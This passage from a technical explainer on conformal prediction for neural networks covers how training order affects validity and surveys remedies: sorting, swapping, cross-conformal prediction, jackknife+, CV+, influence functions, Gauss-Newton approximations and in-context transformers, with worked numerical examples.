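The p-values also become coarser. On Satellite, the smallest possible p-value was 1/200, compared with 1/4,436 for full conformal prediction. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that this limit prevents very confident statements. The limit matters most when a user tests many inputs at once. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 inputs at 5%, the Bonferroni rule raises an alarm only when a p-value is at most 0.00005. A p-value that small requires at least 19,999 calibration examples.

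Rounding makes some calibration sizes better than others. Papadopoulos used sizes q one below a multiple of 100, such as 199, so that ε(q + 1) is a whole number at the usual significance levels ε. At ε = 0.01, the error rate is 1% with 199 examples but about 0.5% with 198, which makes the prediction sets noticeably larger.

Two users who split the same data differently get different networks and calibration scores, so they may report different prediction sets for the same input. Using more of the data for calibration would make the error rate vary less but leave less for training the network. Trying several splits and keeping the one with the smallest prediction sets would be another selection on the calibration data. Averaging the p-values from several splits requires the same factor of 2 as averaging over seeds.

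## Full conformal prediction with networks: remedies and approximations

Split conformal prediction avoids problems with training order by ranking only examples that the network has not trained on, but this leaves fewer examples for training. Other methods use every labelled example both for training and for computing p-values. With a network, these methods must account for training order and the time needed for retraining, which Papadopoulos estimated at 183 days for 2,000 satellite images.

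### Sorting the examples before training

The exact remedy for order dependence that needs the least computation is to sort all n + 1 examples by their contents, for example in the alphabetical order of the bytes that encode them, and then train with a fixed seed. The scores then depend only on the bag, so the p-values are valid for that seed.

Sornwanee also mentions averaging each example's score over all possible training orders, which makes any score symmetric. Both remedies work for the model that predicts the last label it trained on. With the labels 1, 2 and 6, sorting always puts the 6 last, so the model always predicts 6:

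| New label | Score after sorting | p-value | Average score over all orders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1/3 | 2.00 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 1/3 |

Each label is equally likely to be the new one, so both methods give the p-values 1/3, 2/3 and 1 equally often, as they should. Sorting makes p-values valid but doesn't improve a poor score. Here, the sorted version ranks 1 as the strangest label, although 6 is the obvious outlier.

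Averaging over all training orders is infeasible for networks. Twenty examples can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so training once on each order would take 77 billion years at one second per run.

The sorting rule can affect how well the network learns. If the program sorted digits by label and trained in that order, the first batches would contain only 0s. Sorting first and then shuffling with the fixed seed avoids this. The shuffle still works by position, but each position now depends only on the examples' contents. Sorting by image, with the label used only to separate identical images, also helps. The new image then takes the same place whichever digit the program tries, so the ten training runs use the same batches and differ only in one label.

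For leave-one-out scoring, the program has to sort each model's training data separately. It can then safely use the same seed for all the models. Without sorting, using the same seed could make the p-values invalid.

### Moving only the new example

Moving the new example to a random position is also enough, without shuffling the others. The program draws a random number k from 1 to n + 1 and swaps the new example, stored in position n + 1, with the example in position k.

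When the examples are exchangeable, the sequence after the swap has the same distribution for every k, so it gives no information about the new example's position. Training on this sequence gives a list of n + 1 scores, and the new example is equally likely to have any of them. The p-value is therefore valid on average over k. This argument holds for any training algorithm, including one that uses a fixed seed and treats every position differently.

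Barber and colleagues use a more general swap for models that give recent data more influence. They attach a fixed tag to each position, such as a time or a weight in the fit, and swap two examples without moving the tags. The program picks each position with probability equal to its share of the total weight in the p-value. Their bound on lost coverage then holds for any algorithm, including those with asymmetric scores, and still no coverage is lost when the data are exchangeable.

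The swap usually involves recent examples, because they have the most weight. If an example k steps old has weight 0.99ᵏ, the new example moves back fewer than 69 places about half the time. Barber and colleagues expect the effect on most models to be small. An exception is a model that predicts each label from the one before it, because the last position has a large influence on the prediction. They leave to future work the choice of algorithms that tolerate the swap.

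### Cross-conformal prediction

Sorting and swapping still require a training run for every input and candidate label. Cross-conformal prediction needs only a few runs in total. Vovk (2012), in *Cross-conformal predictors*, introduced it as a hybrid of split conformal prediction and cross-validation. The program divides the data into K equal parts, called folds. For each fold, it trains a network on all the other folds and uses it to score both the examples in the fold and the new input with each candidate label. The p-value combines the comparisons from all the folds:

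$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \#\{i \text{ in fold } k : \alpha_i \ge \alpha^{(k)}(y)\}}{n+1} ,$$

where α⁽ᵏ⁾(y) is the new example's score from the network that did not train on fold k. With ten folds, each network trains on 90% of the data, and the ten networks can serve any number of new inputs.

Vovk gave no theorem about validity in 2012 and relied on experiments with a data set of e-mails. A weaker guarantee follows from looking at the folds one at a time. Each fold alone gives an ordinary split conformal p-value, which is valid. If p̄ is the average of these K p-values, a little algebra shows that

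$$p = \bar{p} - \frac{(K-1)(1-\bar{p})}{n+1} .$$

The cross-conformal p-value is therefore slightly smaller than the average. Because twice an average of valid p-values is valid, the error rate is at most 2ε + 2(K − 1)/(n + K). *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) removes the second term by using the true average p̄ instead.

This argument doesn't require symmetric training, because each fold is an ordinary case of split conformal prediction. The held-out examples must still not influence training.

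### Jackknife+ and CV+

For numerical labels, statisticians have long used a similar method called the jackknife. For each of the n old examples, it trains a model on the others and records the residual Rᵢ of the example left out. The prediction interval is centered on the prediction of a model trained on all n examples, and its half-width is a high quantile of the residuals. This takes n + 1 training runs, however many new inputs there are.

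The jackknife has no general coverage guarantee, because it predicts the new label with a model trained on n examples but takes its residuals from models trained on n − 1. In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) construct a learning algorithm that is always less accurate with n examples than with n − 1, for which the jackknife has zero coverage. They also found very poor coverage in a realistic case, least-squares regression with about as many coefficients as examples.

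Their jackknife+ restores the symmetry by predicting the new label with the leave-one-out models as well. If μ₋ᵢ(x) is the prediction for the new input from the model trained without example i, the lower end of the interval is a low quantile of the numbers μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ, and the upper end is a high quantile of the numbers μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. Take the labels 10, 13, 16 and 25 and a model that predicts the average of its training labels:

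| Label left out | Prediction | Residual | Prediction − residual | Prediction + residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 26 |
| 13 | 17 | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 25 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 25 |

At ε = 0.2, the jackknife+ interval runs from the smallest number in the fourth column to the largest in the fifth, or 1 to 26. The jackknife interval is the overall average, 16, plus or minus the largest residual, 12, or 4 to 28.

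The error rate of the jackknife+ is at most 2ε if the data are exchangeable and training is symmetric. The proof sets up a tournament among all n + 1 examples, including the new one with its true label. For each pair, a model trained on the other n − 1 examples predicts both labels, and the example with the larger residual wins. The interval misses the true label only if the new example wins at least (1 − ε)(n + 1) of its n games.

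With 99 old examples and ε = 0.05, the new example would have to win at least 95 of its 99 games for an error to occur. Suppose s of the 100 examples win that many. Each of them has at most four games that it doesn't win. They play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves, and in each of these at least one player doesn't win. Therefore s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 4s, which gives s ≤ 9. Under exchangeability, each of the 100 examples is equally likely to be the new one, so the error rate is at most 9%.

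Barber and colleagues prove that the factor of 2 can't be removed without further assumptions, although their counterexample is highly artificial. They also describe a wider interval, the jackknife-minmax. Its error rate is at most ε, but they found it too conservative in practice. The interval runs from the smallest leave-one-out prediction minus a high quantile of the residuals to the largest prediction plus the same quantile. For the four labels above, it runs from 1 to 30.

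A network satisfies the symmetry condition if the program sorts the training data of each leave-one-out model, or if every model gets its own seed and shuffle. But training n networks is often too expensive. CV+ uses the jackknife+ formula with K folds, so it needs only K networks. Its interval contains every label that cross-conformal prediction would keep, so the bound from the average of the folds applies to it too. For symmetric training, Barber and colleagues prove a second bound, in which the extra term is (1 − K/n)/(K + 1). With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, the two bounds on the error rate are:

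| Folds | Any training | Symmetric training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 43.3% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 19.0% |
| 100 | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | no useful bound | 10.0% |

With about ten folds, the better bound for CV+ holds for any training procedure, so users who apply it to a network don't need to worry about training order or seeds.

### Why these methods are often too cautious with networks

The factor of 2 describes the worst case. With networks, the actual error rate tends to be well below ε, so the prediction sets are larger than necessary. *Computationally efficient versions of conformal predictive distributions* (2019) explains that when training is random and unstable, the p-values from different folds are partly independent, and averages of independent p-values are rarely very low. If two folds gave completely independent p-values, their average would be 0.05 or less only 0.5% of the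 time.

Above a level of one half, the effect reverses. The average of two independent p-values is at most 0.6 with probability 68%. Vovk (2020) warns in *Cross-conformal e-prediction* that too much randomisation can make cross-conformal prediction invalid, but at the levels people use, averaging independent p-values only makes the method more cautious.

Abad and colleagues tested a version of CV+ for classification on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2. Four networks had error rates between 7% and 11%, compared with 16% for logistic regression, a simpler and more stable model. Each figure comes from only 100 test images, but all four networks were far below the permitted 20%.

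Vovk's alternative is to average e-values, because the average of e-values is valid without any correction. If the scores are never negative, one suitable e-value for each fold is the new example's score divided by the average score of the fold with the new example included. Its expected value is 1 when the candidate label is true. The user rejects a label at level ε when the average e-value over the folds is at least 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, the new example's score therefore has to be about 20 times the average score, which is hard to reach with most scores. The results of cross-conformal prediction with e-values depend less on chance than those from a single split. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (Vovk, 2026) averages e-values over several independent random splits instead of folds.

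### Influence functions

Instead of retraining for each candidate label, Abad and colleagues train once and estimate what retraining would have changed. After training, the weights θ are ideally at the lowest point of the average loss. An additional example z changes the loss slightly and so moves the lowest point. The influence function estimates the new position from the gradient of the new example's loss and from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves:

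$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta; z) .$$

Suppose a model predicts the average of 100 labels, which is 50, and the new label is 70. The formula gives a new average of 50.2, while the exact value is 5,070/101, or about 50.198. The method estimates the effect of removing an example by reversing the sign of the change in the formula.

For leave-one-out scoring, the method takes each old example's loss under the trained model, adds the estimated effect of the new example on that loss, and subtracts the estimated effect of the old example itself. It computes the Hessian and the old examples' gradients only once.

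Abad and colleagues compared the estimates with actual retraining for logistic regression on synthetic data. With 1,000 training examples, 50 features and 100 test inputs, full conformal prediction took about five days and the approximation took less than an hour. With 600 training examples, the p-values differed by less than 0.001 on average. Under smoothness assumptions, the error in the scores shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The proof for the version they recommend also relies on a condition that they observed in simulations but did not prove.

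Logistic regression is an easy case because its loss has a single lowest point, which does not depend on the training order. Full conformal prediction with networks took too much computation to run, so nobody knows how close the approximation came to it in the other experiments. The approximation's error rates on CIFAR-10 were between 18% and 21% at ε = 0.2. With a three-layer network, its prediction sets contained about 6.1 of the ten labels, averaged over significance levels from 0 to 20%, compared with 6.6 for split conformal prediction and 7.4 for CV+.

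The estimates can fail when a network memorises its training data. If the network fits an old example perfectly, the gradient of that example's loss is zero, so the formula predicts that removing the example would change nothing. The example's estimated leave-one-out score then stays close to zero, although a network that had never seen the example might predict it badly. The new example would therefore look stranger than it should.

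Network size is another obstacle, because the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Abad and colleagues suggest approximating the Hessian for larger networks.

### The Gauss-Newton method

For numerical labels, influence functions alone would still leave infinitely many candidates to try. Tailor and colleagues solve this problem in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* by treating the trained network as a linear model for small changes in its weights. If f(x) is the network's prediction for the new input and φ is the gradient of that prediction with respect to the weights, adding the candidate label y changes the weights to

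$$\theta(y) \approx \theta + \frac{y - f(x)}{1 + h}\, G^{-1}\varphi , \qquad h = \varphi^{\top} G^{-1} \varphi .$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix G approximates the curvature of the total loss using only gradients of the network's predictions. The number h, called the leverage, is larger for inputs unlike the training data, so the intervals can be wider where training data is sparse. The formula is exact for a linear model. In the example with 100 labels, it gives 50.198.

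The new weights are a linear function of y, so each residual in the linear model is the absolute value of a linear function of y. The p-value can change only where the new example's residual equals that of an old example, and the program can calculate all these points directly. If the model is the average of the labels and the old labels are 10, 13, 16 and 25, a new label y moves the average from 16 to 16 + (y − 16)/5. The new example has the largest residual if y is above 26 or below 1. Its residual equals that of the 10 at y = 26 and that of the 25 at y = 1. At ε = 0.2, the full conformal prediction set is therefore the interval from 1 to 26, the same as the jackknife+ interval.

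Tailor and colleagues tested the method with small networks on public data sets. At a target coverage of 90%, they obtained the following coverage and average interval widths:

| Data set | Examples | Gauss-Newton | Split conformal | Gauss-Newton after a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 87.4%, width 1.59 | 89.6%, width 2.55 | 89.4%, width 1.99 |
| Boston | 506 | 90.6%, width 9.18 | 89.6%, width 10.64 | 90.1%, width 13.10 |
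| Energy | 768 | 88.3%, width 1.46 | 89.4%, width 1.94 | 90.5%, width 1.75 |
| Bike | 10,886 | 89.4%, width 98.8 | 90.3%, width 131.1 | 90.0%, width 128.3 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 87.5%, width 10.24 | 89.8%, width 13.04 | 89.8%, width 12.66 |

On the three small data sets, the Gauss-Newton intervals were 14% to 38% narrower than those of split conformal prediction. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the split method, which used half of its training data for calibration. Part of the gain on Yacht and Energy may also come from coverage slightly below 90%, although Tailor and colleagues judged that chance could explain these shortfalls.

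On the protein data, coverage was 87.5%, 93.0% and 98.2% for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%, a shortfall too large to be due to chance. The method does not guarantee coverage, because the old examples influenced the network through actual training, while the new one enters only through the formula. The two are equivalent for a linear model at the exact minimum of its loss, but a network is not linear, and training often stops before it reaches a minimum.

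The variant in the last column of the table regains the guarantee. It trains the network on half of the data and then keeps the gradients fixed. On the other half, it fits the linear model exactly and applies full conformal prediction to it. This fit is a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), and its unique solution doesn't depend on the order of the examples. The network's training order doesn't matter either, as in split conformal prediction.

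The variant can give much smaller prediction sets than split conformal prediction. Tailor and colleagues used a large image network to locate the faces of cats and dogs in 3,686 photographs, with target coverage of 90%. The average volume of the variant's prediction regions was 60% smaller than with split conformal prediction, and coverage was about the same, at 91.3% against 91.8%. On the Boston dataset, however, the variant's intervals were wider than the split method's.

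### Allowing for the missing example

It is also possible to skip retraining and keep the guarantee, by widening the interval enough to cover the largest change that retraining could have made. Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction*, train one model f on the n old examples. Suppose that adding the new example, with any label, could change the residual of example i by at most τᵢ and its own residual by at most τ_new. The prediction interval is then

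$$f(x) \pm \big( Q_{1-\varepsilon}(R_i + \tau_i) + \tau_{\text{new}} \big) ,$$

where Q is the usual conformal quantile of the enlarged residuals. This interval contains every label that full conformal prediction would keep, so its coverage is at least as high. An earlier method by Ndiaye (2022) used the same principle but needed a new training run for each input.

The difficulty is finding a good τ. Lee and Zhang derive one for stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, T epochs and a learning rate η. If the loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys, and the learning rate is small enough, then for absolute residuals

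$$\tau_i = T\,\eta\,\nu_i\,\rho ,$$

where ρ limits the size of the new example's gradient and νᵢ limits how fast the prediction for example i changes with the weights. In each epoch, the new example would have added one step of length at most ηρ, and with a convex loss the later steps can't amplify the difference. With 15 epochs and η = 0.001, τᵢ is 0.015 times νᵢρ. The bound holds wherever the new example would have fallen in the training order, so a random shuffle is enough to make the imagined full training run symmetric on average.

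Networks do not have convex losses, so later steps can amplify a small difference. Lee and Zhang prove a bound for this case too, in which the following sum replaces T:

$$\kappa + \kappa^2 + \dots + \kappa^T , \qquad \kappa = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \eta\,\beta_i) ,$$

where βᵢ limits how fast the gradient for example i changes with the weights. If every βᵢ is 1, η is 0.001 and T is 15, the sum is about 37 for 100 training examples, compared with 15 in the convex case. For 1,000 examples it is about 5 million, and the interval becomes useless.

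Lee and Zhang found that real networks are far more stable than this, and they suggest using the convex bound anyway. They tested it on house prices and diabetes progression, with a network of 20 hidden units trained for 30 epochs. Coverage stayed close to the target on these two small data sets, but it isn't guaranteed without a convex loss.

### Models that read examples from a prompt

Some networks can learn from new examples without changing their weights. A transformer, the kind of network used for language models, can do this through in-context learning, in which it reads labelled examples as part of its input and then predicts the label of another input. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes transformers for tables of data that learn to do this from many synthetic data sets. With such a model, full conformal prediction no longer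 needs a training run for each candidate label. The program adds the new example to the other examples, with each candidate label in turn, and runs the trained network again.

Order then matters in prediction rather than in training. Language models normally read from left to right, so if we measured how well one predicts each label in a prompt, it would have no earlier examples to help with the first label and all of them to help with the last. A new example that always came last would tend to look too ordinary, and the prediction sets would be too large.

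Deng, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction*, solve this by changing which parts of the input the transformer can attend to. The input contains all n + 1 labelled examples, followed by the same n + 1 inputs without labels as queries. The examples can all attend to one another, while each query can attend only to the examples and itself. The predictions then don't depend on the order of the examples, so the scores are symmetric. They also state that standard stochastic gradient training satisfies this symmetry condition, but it generally does not when the seed is fixed.

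They tested their method on identifying which of four radio symbols a transmitter had sent, with 19 labelled examples and a coverage target of 90%. All the methods they compared had coverage of about 90%. Theirs had the smallest sets, averaging 1.22 symbols, partly because they had trained the transformer to produce small sets. It took about 3 milliseconds per input, compared with about 60 for full conformal prediction with a network that had to be adapted to each candidate label.

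This is single-fit scoring, because each query can draw on its own labelled example. A transformer could therefore copy the label instead of predicting it, which would make the prediction sets as uninformative as those from an ordinary network that has memorised its labels.

*From predictions to confidence intervals* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to numerical labels, using a simplified transformer for linear regression. Reordering the input examples only reorders the transformer's predictions in the same way, so its scores are symmetric. The program tries a grid of candidate labels that extends beyond the smallest and largest observed labels by a quarter of their range. The transformer can process all the candidates in parallel, but a true label outside the grid or between two of its points needs separate treatment.

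Users of an ordinary language model usually can't change how it processes a prompt, but they can control the order of the examples. If the model's output is deterministic, sorting all the examples in the prompt or putting the new one in a random position works as it does for training.
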